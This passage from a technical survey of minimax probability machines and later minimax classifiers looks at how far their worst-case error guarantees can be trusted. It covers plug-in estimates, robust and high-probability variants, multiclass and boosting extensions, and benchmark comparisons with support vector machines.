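The kernel version also changes which distributions the adversary can choose. The covariance of the pair (x, x²) involves the third and fourth moments of x, so fixing it rules out some distributions that the linear MPM has to allow for. This helps explain why Lanckriet and colleagues obtained a higher guaranteed accuracy with the Gaussian kernel than with the linear version on all five of their benchmark data sets. However, the adversary may choose any distribution in the feature space with the right moments,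 including ones that put mass on pairs such as (1, 9), which no real input can produce because 1² isn't 9. The error bound is still valid, but it may be higher than necessary.

The classifier's guarantee depends on covariances that have to be estimated from data. The kernel version solves an optimisation problem with one variable for each training example, and its feature space often has more dimensions than there are examples. When it does, the sample can only partly determine the covariances.

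## How far can its error guarantee be trusted?

The theorem behind the MPM's guarantee assumes that the mean and covariance of each class are known. In practice, users compute them from the training sample and treat these *plug-in estimates* as the true values, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

### The original experiments

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on five standard data sets. One, Twonorm, is artificial and has two Gaussian classes. The other four come from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and cover breast tumours, radar returns from the ionosphere, diabetes among Pima women and sonar echoes. The researchers split each set at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 splits. They chose the width of the Gaussian kernel by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that did best on held-out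 data. The table shows their results as percentages, next to those of support vector machines (SVMs).

| Data set | Linear MPM, guaranteed accuracy | Linear MPM, test accuracy | Linear SVM, test accuracy | Kernel MPM, guaranteed accuracy | Kernel MPM, test accuracy | Kernel SVM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 97.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
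| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

As a classifier, the MPM was about as accurate as the SVM. The linear version beat the linear SVM on three of the five data sets, and the kernel version beat the kernel SVM on two. Most of the gaps are small and the table has no error bars, so these results don't show which method is better. The data sets are also tiny by current standards, and the results are now mainly interesting as a check on the bound.

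The bound held, on average, in all ten comparisons, but it was very loose. On Pima diabetes, the linear MPM guaranteed an accuracy of 31.2%, which is worse than random guessing, and achieved 73.8%.

The Gaussian formula turns the same κ into a different prediction. On Pima diabetes, κ is about 0.67, which would mean an accuracy of 75% if both classes were Gaussian, very close to the real figure. On sonar, the Gaussian prediction is 90%, but the real figure is 75.1%. The real accuracy is above the worst-case guarantee and below the Gaussian prediction on all five data sets.

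Huang and colleagues later reran the MPM on six data sets, replacing sonar with heart disease and voting records. They also checked each class separately, and the bound held again. This is a better test because the theorem bounds the error within each class, and good overall accuracy can hide a failure in the smaller class.

The bound holds so often because the training sample is itself a distribution, and its means and covariances are exactly the plug-in estimates. The theorem therefore applies to it, so the share of training examples that the MPM gets wrong in either class can't exceed the plug-in bound. The bound can fail only on new data, and only if the error there exceeds the training error by more than the gap between the training error and the bound. On Pima diabetes the bound was 43 points above the test error, so it could have held even if the estimates were badly wrong.

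### What goes wrong with estimated moments

Lanckriet and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that the effect of using estimated means and covariances in place of the true ones still needed investigation. Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues, who worked on making the method faster, say it assumes only that good estimates of these quantities exist, but such estimates are hard to get when data are scarce.

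Huang and colleagues trained the MPM on 10 examples from each of two Gaussian classes in two dimensions. The class means were 6 units apart, and the standard deviations along the line between them were 1 and √3. The predicted accuracy was 99.1%, but the accuracy on fresh data was 93.0%.

They call this a violation of the lower bound, which is only partly right. The 99.1% comes from the Gaussian formula. The distribution-free guarantee at the same κ is about 85%, which the classifier met comfortably. But the 85% is also too high, because it uses estimated means and covariances. With the true values, the best achievable κ is 6/(1 + √3) ≈ 2.2, so no linear classifier can guarantee more than 83% for these classes. The test accuracy doesn't reveal this because Gaussian data are far from the worst case.

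An excess of two points is small, but the problem gets much worse as the number of features grows. With many directions to choose from, the MPM overfits by picking those in which the classes happen to have a small spread in the sample.

In extreme cases the guarantee can be completely wrong. Suppose there are 10 examples of each class and 19 features, all random noise with the same distribution in both classes. Unless the points happen to line up in some special way, some weighted sum of the features takes one value on all 10 examples of the first class and a different value on all 10 of the second. (Finding it means solving 20 linear equations in 20 unknowns, which are the 19 weights and one of the two values, with the gap between the values fixed at 1.) Both estimated variances are zero in that direction, so κ is infinite and the guaranteed accuracy is 100%, although the true accuracy is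 50%.

With a Gaussian kernel, this happens on every data set in which no input appears in both classes, because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. In exact arithmetic the plug-in guarantee is then always 100%, even if the labels are random. The kernel guarantees in the table are below 100%, so something must have kept the estimated variances above zero, perhaps rounding in the solver or a small constant added to the matrices, which makes those figures hard to interpret. On Twonorm, the two groups of researchers report almost the same linear guarantee, 80.2% and 80.1%. With a Gaussian kernel, Lanckriet and colleagues report 83.6% and Huang and colleagues report 91.7%, although the test accuracies are within a point of each other.

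### Leaving room for error

The inventors of the MPM proposed a repair in 2002, which Lanckriet and colleagues describe as a simple modification of the input data. The designer enlarges the ambiguity set, so that the adversary can choose the moments as well as the distribution, as long as the moments stay close to the estimates. In the version that El Ghaoui presented, the true mean x̄ and covariance Σₓ of a class must satisfy

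$$(\bar{x} - \hat{x})^\top \Sigma_x^{-1} (\bar{x} - \hat{x}) \leq \nu^2, \qquad \|\Sigma_x - \hat{\Sigma}_x\| \leq \rho$$

where x̂ and Σ̂ₓ are the estimates. The first condition keeps the estimated mean within a Mahalanobis distance ν of the true one. The second limits the error in the covariance matrix to ρ, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The adversary uses both freedoms to bring the class closer to the boundary. Moving the mean can shift its projection by at most ν standard deviations, so a class that needs to be κ standard deviations from the boundary now needs to be κ + ν away. Changing the covariance can raise the projected variance aᵀΣ̂ₓa by at most ρ‖a‖², which is the same as adding ρ to every diagonal entry of the matrix. Together these give the new constraint, shown here for class y:

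$$b - a^\top \hat{y} \geq (\kappa + \nu)\sqrt{a^\top(\hat{\Sigma}_y + \rho I)\,a}$$

If ν is the same for both classes, this is the ordinary MPM with Σ̂ + ρI in place of each covariance matrix. The designer solves that problem, calls its optimal value κ, and subtracts ν at the end. The worst-case error is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \max(0,\ \kappa - \nu)^2}$$

If ν is larger than κ, the true means might be on the wrong sides of the boundary, and the worst-case error is 100%.

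In El Ghaoui's two-feature illustration, where κ is 2.87, setting ν = 1 raises the worst-case error from 10.8% to 22.2%, and ν = 1.87 raises it to 50%.

An error in the means changes only the bound, whereas ρ also moves the boundary. In the one-feature example, with means 0 and 6 and standard deviations 1 and 2, setting ρ = 1 raises the variances from 1 and 4 to 2 and 5. The threshold moves from 2 to 2.3, away from the tighter class, because adding the same amount to both variances increases the smaller one proportionally more. The worst-case error rises from 20% to 27%. The extra term, ρ‖a‖², also removes the absurd 100% guarantee in the noise example, since no direction can now have zero variance. It penalises large weights, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting, known as *regularisation*.

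Huang and colleagues tried this repair on their 20 training points. The predicted accuracy fell from 99.1% to 87.3%, and the test accuracy rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. They used a single ν for both classes in this run, so the entire improvement came from ρ. Without the Gaussian assumption, however, the 87.3% prediction becomes a guarantee of about 57%, compared with the 83% that perfect knowledge of the moments would guarantee.

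One draw of 20 points is weak evidence, and the authors set ν and ρ from the true moments, which are available only in a simulation. For real problems they suggest using the central limit theorem, or resampling the data to see how much the estimates vary. They didn't run the repaired version on their real data sets, on the grounds that the ordinary bounds were already well below the test accuracies. This is a poor reason because a loose bound will fall below the test accuracy whether or not the estimates are accurate.

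For a class with n features and N examples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample mean and the true mean is exactly n/N, so ν should be at least about √(n/N). With 10 features and 1,000 examples this is 0.1, which hardly matters. Sonar has 60 features and roughly 100 training examples per class, so ν should be about 0.77. The linear MPM's κ on that data set was only 1.29. Subtracting 0.77 cuts the guaranteed accuracy from 62% to a useless 21%, even before allowing for errors in the covariances, which have far more entries to estimate.

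### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The √(n/N) rule gives no usable value of ν in a kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space. In *Estimating the moments of a random vector with applications* (2003), Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini proved a bound on the error of an estimated mean that doesn't depend on the dimension. Such a bound is possible if the error is measured by ordinary distance instead of Mahalanobis distance. Under a Gaussian kernel every feature vector has length 1, so the average squared distance between the estimated and true means is at most 1/N. With 100 examples the typical error is no more than 0.1. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini also used kernels to extend the bound to higher moments, and applied the results to the robust minimax classifier.

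Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017), in *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, built this kind of result into the training. They point out that plug-in estimates can lead to false bounds and worse classifiers. Their method starts from upper limits on the gap between the true and estimated moments, which hold with high probability over the draw of the training sample. It then finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all moments within those limits. This regularises each class separately, in proportion to how uncertain its moments are, so a class with few examples would normally be regularised more than a class with many. Their experiments support their cautious claim that this can produce better classifiers when data are limited.

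The bound now has a probability of failure. If each of the four limits (on the mean and covariance of each class) fails in at most 1.25% of samples, all four hold in at least 95% of samples. Higher confidence requires wider limits, which raise the worst-case error.

Any method of this type also has to give up some of the MPM's original appeal, that it assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, except that one input in 10,000 is 1,000 units away from the rest, its true standard deviation is about 10. A sample of 100 will miss those rare inputs 99% of the time, and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. The designer therefore has to assume something about extreme values, for example that all inputs lie within a known range. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition automatically, but raw measurements may not.

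Other researchers reached similar guarantees by different routes. In *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers*, Honorio and Jaakkola (2014) studied the worst-case risk of a fixed linear classifier at a given mean and covariance. They derived finite-sample guarantees that don't depend on the dimension, and a much sharper bound for *sub-Gaussian* data, whose tails are about as light as a Gaussian's or lighter. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) builds confidence ranges into its ambiguity set from the start, because exact averages would require infinite data.

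### A guarantee or a training criterion?

The plug-in guarantee is somewhat informative. On the five original data sets, the linear MPM's guarantees rank the problems in the same order as its test accuracies. Huang and colleagues call the bound a performance indicator, which seems fair if that means a rough guide to which problems are hard.

The guarantee is much less useful for choosing between classifiers on the same problem. Switching to a Gaussian kernel raised the guarantee on breast cancer from 84.4% to 92.7%, while test accuracy rose only from 97.2% to 97.3%. A more flexible classifier tends to have a higher plug-in guarantee even on noise, although Lanckriet and colleagues read the higher guarantees as a sign that kernels produce more powerful boundaries. If the bound reliably estimated future accuracy, they could have picked the kernel width that maximised it, but they used cross-validation.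 Strohmann and colleagues likewise say that the method needs extensive cross-validation to choose its kernels.

Held-out data also give a far better guarantee. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of 1,000 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 9%, without knowing any moments. For the MPM to guarantee the same 9%, κ would have to be about 3.2, and the true error rate on Gaussian classes that far apart would be 0.07%.

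The test-set guarantee assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the test data. The MPM's bound covers every distribution whose moments are within the allowance, so in principle it protects against some shifts, but only those that change the shape of each class while its mean and covariance stay almost fixed. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the average brightness of its images will probably change too, which moves the mean.

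In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues argue that the worst-case assumption may not suit nearly Gaussian data, and they develop Gaussian versions of two MPM variants. For the original MPM, this objection applies only to the error estimate, not the boundary, so the method can produce a good classifier even when its guarantee is far too pessimistic.

The bound is therefore useful mainly as a training criterion, and is a poor estimate of the error rate. The main exception is when a designer has no individual records to test on. For example, a hospital might refuse to share its patients' data but publish the means and covariances of two large groups. The designer could then train an MPM from those figures alone, and with many patients and few features, the necessary ν and ρ would be small enough for the guarantee to be informative.

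## How did later minimax classifiers change the design?

The MPM handles only two classes, gives them equal worst-case errors, and restricts the adversary through each class's mean and covariance. Later researchers dropped these restrictions one or two at a time, usually to get a tighter bound or handle more kinds of problem. Most of these changes made the method more complicated.

### Unequal class errors

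Huang and colleagues saw no reason why both classes should have the same worst-case error. Their *minimum error* MPM minimises the average of the two errors, weighted by how common the classes are. Let α and β be the guaranteed accuracies on classes x and y, and let θ be the share of inputs that come from x. The designer solves

$$\max_{\alpha,\,\beta,\,a}\ \theta\alpha + (1-\theta)\beta \quad \text{such that} \quad \kappa(\alpha)\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_x a} + \kappa(\beta)\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a} \leq 1, \quad a^\top(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) = 1$$

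where κ(α) = √(α/(1 − α)), as in the original method. The adversary chooses each class's distribution separately, so both errors can reach their worst values together, and the objective is the guaranteed overall accuracy.

Suppose the two classes in the one-feature example, with means 0 and 6 and standard deviations 1 and 2, are equally common. The best threshold then moves from 2 to about 2.45. The worst-case error of the lower class falls from 20% to 14.3%, that of the upper class rises from 20% to 24.1%, and the average of the two falls from 20% to 19.2%.

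That is a small gain, and it depends on knowing θ, which the MPM doesn't need. If the upper class grew to 90% of the inputs, the new threshold's worst-case error would be 23.1%, while the old one's would still be 20%.

Assuming that the classes are Gaussian changes the new boundary but not the MPM's. In the example, the best threshold moves from 2.45 to 2.22, where the class densities cross. The designer therefore has to decide whether to believe the assumption before drawing the boundary.

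The biggest drawback is that the optimisation problem is no longer convex. A class whose mean is d standard deviations from the boundary has a guaranteed accuracy of d²/(1 + d²). Maximisation is easier when this function is concave, but it is convex where the accuracy is below 25%. Take two equally common classes with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. A threshold halfway between the means guarantees 20% accuracy for each class. Moving it onto either mean guarantees nothing for that class and 50% for the other, an average of 25%. Among thresholds from one mean to the other, the two means are therefore separate optima and the midpoint is the worst choice. Huang and colleagues argue that the objective is often concave when the classes are well separated, and they found this on most of their data sets, but they have no general proof.

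Their algorithm fixes β, finds the best α, and then adjusts β. The inner step is a useful method in its own right, the *biased* MPM. It suits cases where one kind of error matters more, such as missing a disease. The designer sets an acceptable guaranteed accuracy β₀ for the less important class and maximises the guarantee for the other:

$$\kappa(\alpha) = \max_a\ \frac{1 - \kappa(\beta_0)\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a}}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_x a}} \quad \text{such that} \quad a^\top(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) = 1$$

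This ratio is *pseudo-concave* rather than concave, so every local optimum is still global. In the running example, suppose the upper class has the disease and the designer accepts a guaranteed accuracy of 50% for the healthy class. The threshold drops to 1, and the worst-case error for the sick falls from 20% to 13.8%.

On a heart disease data set, lowering β₀ raised the test accuracy for patients with the disease, and both classes stayed above their guarantees. Huang and colleagues contrast this with weighted support vector machines, where the designer must choose the error weights by trial and error. However, the guarantees are so loose that β₀ is a poor guide to the accuracy the designer will get. With β₀ at zero, the classifier still classified roughly half of the healthy people correctly.

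On ordinary accuracy, the linear minimum error version beat the MPM by 3.7 points on the ionosphere data and was within about a point of it on the other five data sets. Its guaranteed accuracy was higher. On the Pima diabetes data, the guarantee rose from 32.0% for the MPM to 41.3%, but this combined 62.9% for one class with 0.9% for the other. The second class makes up about 35% of the data, so it must be the women with diabetes. Classifying every woman as healthy would guarantee 65%, but the algorithm excludes that rule because it requires each class mean to stay on its own side of the boundary.

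### More than two classes

Kitahara and colleagues extended the MPM to m classes. Each class i gets a linear function aᵢᵀz + bᵢ, and the classifier picks the class whose function has the lowest value at the input z.

The exact minimax problem is hard with three or more classes, because the MPM's moment theorem applies only when the region of errors is convex. The classifier gets an input from class i wrong if any other class has a lower value than class i. The region of errors therefore combines the wrong sides of several flat boundaries and generally isn't convex. Kitahara and colleagues knew of no efficient way to solve the problem in this form.

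With m classes, later minimax classifiers minimise the worst *pairwise* error instead of the true worst-case error. A pairwise error is the probability that one particular rival beats the correct class. The true worst-case error is at least the largest pairwise error. If every pairwise error is at most β̄, the true worst-case error is at most (m − 1)β̄, because any of the m − 1 rivals can beat the correct class. For a fixed target error, the problem is a second-order cone program, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible targets, reaching an accuracy of 0.001 after ten halvings.

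| Data set | Classes | Guaranteed pairwise accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy of linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 78.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Wine | 3 | 86.0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Glass | 6 | 31.2% | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| Vehicle | 4 | 25.4% | 78.0% | 80.9% |

These accuracies come from the same data that supplied the means and covariances, so they show only that the method fits about as well as a support vector machine. The guarantees weaken quickly as classes are added. For iris, a pairwise error of 22% allows a total error of 44%, and for glass and vehicle the limit on total error is above 100%.

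### One model for several linear classifiers

The MPM's geometric form, with two ellipsoids that grow until they touch, suggests trying other shapes. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* does this by letting the adversary pick a representative point for each class from sets 𝒰₊ and 𝒰₋, while the designer picks the direction that keeps the two points furthest apart:

$$\max_{\|w\| = 1}\ \min_{x_+ \in \mathcal{U}_+,\ x_- \in \mathcal{U}_-}\ (x_+ - x_-)^\top w$$

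If the set representing each class is the convex hull of its training points (all their weighted averages) and the hulls don't overlap, the solution is the basic support vector machine. Capping the weight on any one point shrinks the hulls and gives the soft-margin version, which tolerates some training errors. If the sets are ellipsoids that just touch, the solution is the MPM. Fisher's discriminant comes from a single ellipsoid centred on the difference between the class means, with covariance Σₓ + Σᵧ, that is just large enough to reach the origin.

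When the sets are apart, the problem is convex and amounts to finding the shortest distance between them, but overlap makes it non-convex. For ellipsoids that don't touch, the answer is a known mixture of the MPM and the support vector machine, in which the designer sets tolerable error rates and maximises the margin. The paper supplies the first method for overlapping ellipsoids, because earlier researchers had found that the support vector machine often generalised better when they extended it to overlapping hulls. The algorithm provably stops after finitely many steps, but the paper doesn't test it on data.

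The adversary in this model picks points, whereas a DRO adversary picks distributions. The paper connects the two models by proving that, for smooth surrogate losses, the solution nearly minimises a worst-case expected loss. For the logistic loss and inputs within distance 1 of the origin, the gap is at most 0.125.

### Fixing averages that involve the label

All of these methods describe each class separately and then look for a linear boundary. In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farzan Farnia and David Tse allow any classifier, including one that randomises. Their adversary can reassign the labels freely as long as the distribution of the inputs matches the training sample exactly and the average of the label times each feature matches it approximately.

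A small example shows why randomising helps. (Y is again the label, +1 or −1.) Suppose the input X is 1 or 2, each half the time. In the training data, 60% of the labels are +1 when X = 1 and 80% when X = 2. The average of XY is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.7$$

and the adversary has to keep it there.

Always predicting +1 gives a training error of 30%. But the adversary can raise the error to 40% while keeping the average at 0.7, by making every label +1 at X = 2 and only 20% of them +1 at X = 1. The other deterministic rules do worse.

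Now suppose the designer always predicts +1 at X = 2, but does so only 75% of the time at X = 1. The chance of an error is then ½ − XY/4 in all four cases. The adversary can't change the average of XY, which is 0.7, so the average error is ½ − 0.7/4 = 32.5% whatever the adversary does. A deterministic rule can't make the average error independent of the adversary here, because its error on each example has to be 0 or 1.

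The best the adversary can do is to make the labels as unpredictable as the fixed average allows. In the example that means a fair coin at X = 1 and 85% positive labels at X = 2, where even the best classifier has an error of 32.5%. Farnia and Tse treat this lowest achievable error as a generalised form of entropy, so they name the method the *maximum entropy machine*. For two classes it predicts +1 with probability (1 + wᵀX)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and finds the weights w by minimising

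$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1 - m_i}{2},\ -m_i\right\} + \epsilon\|w\|_*, \qquad m_i = y_i\, w^\top x_i$$

Here ε is the allowed error in the averages, and ‖w‖\* measures the size of the weights. This problem is convex, unlike minimising training errors directly. It resembles a support vector machine with a slightly different hinge loss, but this loss follows from the 0-1 loss and the ambiguity set. With the same kind of set, the logarithmic loss leads to logistic regression and the squared loss to linear regression, so both methods also have a minimax justification.

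In averages over 1,000 random splits, the test errors were:

| Data set | Maximum entropy machine | SVM | MPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| Credit | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Chess endgames | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Promoters | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Votes | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Hepatitis | 17% | 20% | 18% |

The new method beat the support vector machine on five of the six, which is decent evidence that it classifies well. But if the features are continuous, its guarantee does not cover the true distribution, because the adversary can use only the training inputs. Farnia and Tse prove a separate bound on how far the worst-case error can exceed the best achievable one, but it is very weak. With inputs of length at most 1, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, it allows a gap of up to 94 percentage points at 95% confidence.

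### Minimax risk classifiers

*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* removes the restriction on the inputs. The designer picks a list of bounded features Φ(x, y) that may depend on both the input and the label. Let τ be their averages in the training sample and λ the margins of error. The ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,p : |\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi(X, Y)] - \tau| \leq \lambda\,\}$$

where the inequality applies to each feature separately. If λ comes from confidence intervals, the true distribution is in the set with a probability that the designer chooses.

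Rare extreme values make estimated covariances unreliable, a problem that bounded features avoid. The intervals also widen slowly as features are added. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that every average is within 0.023 of its true value.

A minimax risk classifier (MRC) has the lowest worst-case error over this set among all possible rules. Let h(y|x) be the probability that the rule gives label y to input x. The derivation uses the same idea as the small example, which is to tie the error to averages that the adversary can't move far. Suppose that for some weights μ and some number ν,

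$$h(y|x) \geq \Phi(x, y)^\top \mu - \nu \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

The expected error is 1 − 𝔼[h(Y|X)], so it is at most 1 + ν − 𝔼[Φ]ᵀμ. Every distribution in the set has 𝔼[Φ] within λ of τ, so the expected error is at most 1 + ν − τᵀμ + λᵀ|μ|.

The probabilities h(y|x) must add up to 1 at each input, so such a rule exists only if the lower limits on them don't add up to more than 1 over any group of labels C. The smallest ν that meets this condition is φ(μ), and the designer solves

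$$\min_\mu\ 1 - \tau^\top \mu + \varphi(\mu) + \lambda^\top|\mu|, \qquad \varphi(\mu) = \max_{x,\ C}\ \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \Phi(x, y)^\top \mu - 1}{|C|}$$

The function φ is a maximum of linear functions, so the problem is convex. A duality argument shows that its minimum equals the minimax error, so the bound is tight. Randomised rules are essential here because they let h(y|x) take any value from 0 to 1. If it could only be 0 or 1, finding the best rule would require a combinatorial search.

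In practice people usually want a deterministic classifier, so they choose the label with the highest score Φ(x, y)ᵀμ. Its error is at most twice that of the randomised rule, because whenever the highest-scoring label is wrong, the randomised rule gives the correct label a probability of at most one half and so errs at least half the time. If the randomised rule's error is guaranteed to be at most 20%, the deterministic rule's is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 40%, although the deterministic rule often does better than the randomised one.

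### Training on larger data sets

The maximum in φ makes MRCs slow to train. Most machine learning algorithms minimise an average over examples, so they can work on a few at a time, but the MRC objective depends on the worst input and the worst group of labels. Written as a linear program over the training inputs, the problem has 2ᵏ − 1 constraints per input for k classes, or 1,023 for ten classes and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

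Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and features, solve the small problem, add the constraints that its solution violates most, and repeat. The worst group of labels of a given size always contains the highest-scoring labels, so the algorithm doesn't have to check every group. It sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time until the value stops rising.

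They tested this on 14 data sets. On the MNIST handwritten digits, training took about 42 minutes, compared with 50 hours for the earlier MRC algorithm. On CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 100 classes, it took 27 hours, and the earlier algorithm couldn't finish. They describe the speedup for many classes as about 100-fold, but the largest ratio in their results is 72. On text data with tens of thousands of features, training was only two to three times faster than solving the full linear program. A comparable method for support vector machines trained on one of those text collections in 4 minutes, while the MRC needed over two hours.

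For the image data, a neural network first converted each picture into 512 numbers, and the MRC replaced only the final step.

### Boosting with wrong labels

Boosting methods such as AdaBoost combine many simple rules, often small decision trees, into one classifier. They tend to work well until some of the training labels are wrong. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that a large family of these methods, those that minimise an average convex loss, can fail badly when even a tiny fraction of the labels are wrong.

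Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, built a minimax alternative called RMBoost. The features are the simple rules themselves. For every rule r in the collection, the adversary has to keep the average of Y·r(X) within λ of its training value. The minimax problem becomes

$$\min_\mu\ \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, r(x_i)^\top \mu + \lambda\|\mu\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad |r(x)^\top \mu| \leq \frac{1}{2} \text{ for every } x$$

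where r(x) now lists the outputs of all the rules. The classifier predicts +1 with probability ½ + r(x)ᵀμ.

Two features of this problem limit the damage from wrong labels. The constraint caps the score, so a mislabelled example can't dominate training with a huge loss, as it can in AdaBoost. Also, if every label has the same chance of being flipped, say 10%, all the averages of Y·r(X) shrink by the same factor, 0.8. With enough data λ is negligible, so this scaling leaves the best μ unchanged. The paper also bounds the harm from uneven or deliberate label changes, which earlier theory mostly ignored, but that bound grows with the share of wrong labels.

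Across eight data sets, AdaBoost's average error was 18.3% with clean labels and 22.3% after the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. RMBoost's rose from 17.9% to 19.7%. Results on a single data set vary by several points between runs, so the averages are more convincing than the individual comparisons. Mazuelas and Álvarez acknowledge that their algorithm is poorly suited to very large training sets.

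The worst-case errors that RMBoost computes are much closer to the actual errors than the MPM's are. On the diabetes data set, the computed worst case was 25% and the test error was 26%. The test error also exceeded the computed worst case on two of the other seven data sets with clean labels. The experiments used λ = 1/√n, a default that is too small to ensure that the set contains the true distribution. The program also enforces its constraints only at the training inputs, and the formal guarantee adds a correction for that. Without a larger λ and this correction, the computed figure is a good estimate of the error but not an upper bound.

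### Between the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy

Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is −log h when the network gives probability h to the correct label. A confident prediction that disagrees with the label is very costly, which is a problem if the label is wrong. *Generalised cross-entropy* softens this with the loss

$$\ell_\gamma = \gamma\left(1 - h^{1/\gamma}\right)$$

At γ = 1 this loss is the probability of an error under a randomised rule, and it approaches cross-entropy as γ grows. If h is 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the loss at γ = 1.4 is 1.35.

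The usual generalized cross-entropy loss turns the network's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the loss non-convex in the scores. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) instead derive the conversion from the minimax problem, so the loss is convex in the scores, though not in the weights of a deep network. They also go back to fixing the distribution of the inputs, as the maximum entropy machine does. This makes the objective an average over examples, so they can train whole networks with standard methods.

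The table shows test accuracy with clean training labels and after the researchers randomly corrupted 40% of them.

| Data set | Cross-entropy, clean | Usual generalised, clean | Minimax, clean | Cross-entropy, 40% noise | Usual generalised, 40% noise | Minimax, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
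| SVHN | 93.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 52.7 |

Both generalised losses give much higher accuracy than cross-entropy when many labels are wrong, but the minimax version is no more accurate than the usual one overall. Its clearer advantage is more realistic probabilities. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-100, its calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) was 23.5%, against 37.2% for the usual version. Cross-entropy's was only 6.1%, but its accuracy was much lower. The minimax version also did better on WebVision, a set of web images with real labelling mistakes, where the usual version underfitted.

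With clean labels, the minimax form of the pure 0-1 loss was less accurate than the minimax generalised loss on all four data sets, by between 1 and 2 points. A main attraction of MRCs was that they could minimise the 0-1 loss directly, but in these networks a compromise between that loss and cross-entropy worked better.

In principle, the new method's worst-case loss still bounds the error. In these experiments, however, a search over common values set the margin-of-error parameter to 0.00001, far smaller than a 95% confidence level would require. The networks also learned their features from the same examples used to compute the averages, but the confidence intervals assume features fixed in advance.

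## Which distributions should the adversary be allowed to choose?

The classifiers described so far mostly restrict the adversary by fixing averages, such as the mean and covariance of each class. A designer can instead build the ambiguity set around the training sample and let the adversary change it by a limited amount. The adversary may then change how often each observed example occurs, or move the examples, with longer moves counting more towards the limit.

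### One classifier and four adversaries

Suppose a linear classifier gets all five of its training examples right. They lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the boundary, and each has a probability of 0.2. An example that reaches the boundary counts as an error, and the adversary can't change labels.

| What the adversary may do | Worst-case error | How the adversary achieves it |
|---|---|---|
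| Choose any distribution with the same mean and variance | 18.2% | Puts 18.2% of the mass on the boundary and the rest at 3.67 |
| Reweight the five points | 0% | Every available point is correct, so no weights cause an error |
| Move the points by 0.4 on average | 30% | Moves the nearest point and half of the next one to the boundary |
| Move every point by at most 1 | 20% | Moves the nearest point to the boundary |

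The distances have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so the boundary is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 standard deviations from the mean. The one-sided inequality behind the MPM gives a worst-case error of 1/(1 + 4.5) = 18.2%. Suppose the adversary can instead move the points by an average of 0.4. The nearest point has mass 0.2 and is at distance 1, so moving it to the boundary uses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of that average. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move a mass of 0.1 from distance 2, so the error is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 30%.

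The budgets of 0.4 and 1 are arbitrary, so these figures don't rank the sets by severity. It is more useful to compare what each figure depends on. If the nearest point lay at 0.01 instead of 1, the classifier would be much more fragile, and the adversary with an average budget of 0.4 could cause a 40% error. The error under the reweighting adversary would still be 0%.

### Fixing the moments

Let Z stand for a whole example, input and label together. Kuhn and colleagues define a *moment ambiguity set* as

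$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : \mathbb{E}_P[f(Z)] \in \mathcal{F}\}$$

where f lists the quantities whose averages the designer restricts, and ℱ holds the values that those averages may take. The MPM, with one set per class, and minimax risk classifiers both use sets of this form.

To allow for errors in estimated moments, El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry gave each moment a lower and an upper limit in 2003. Delage and Ye's 2010 version, now the better known, builds the set from an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂:

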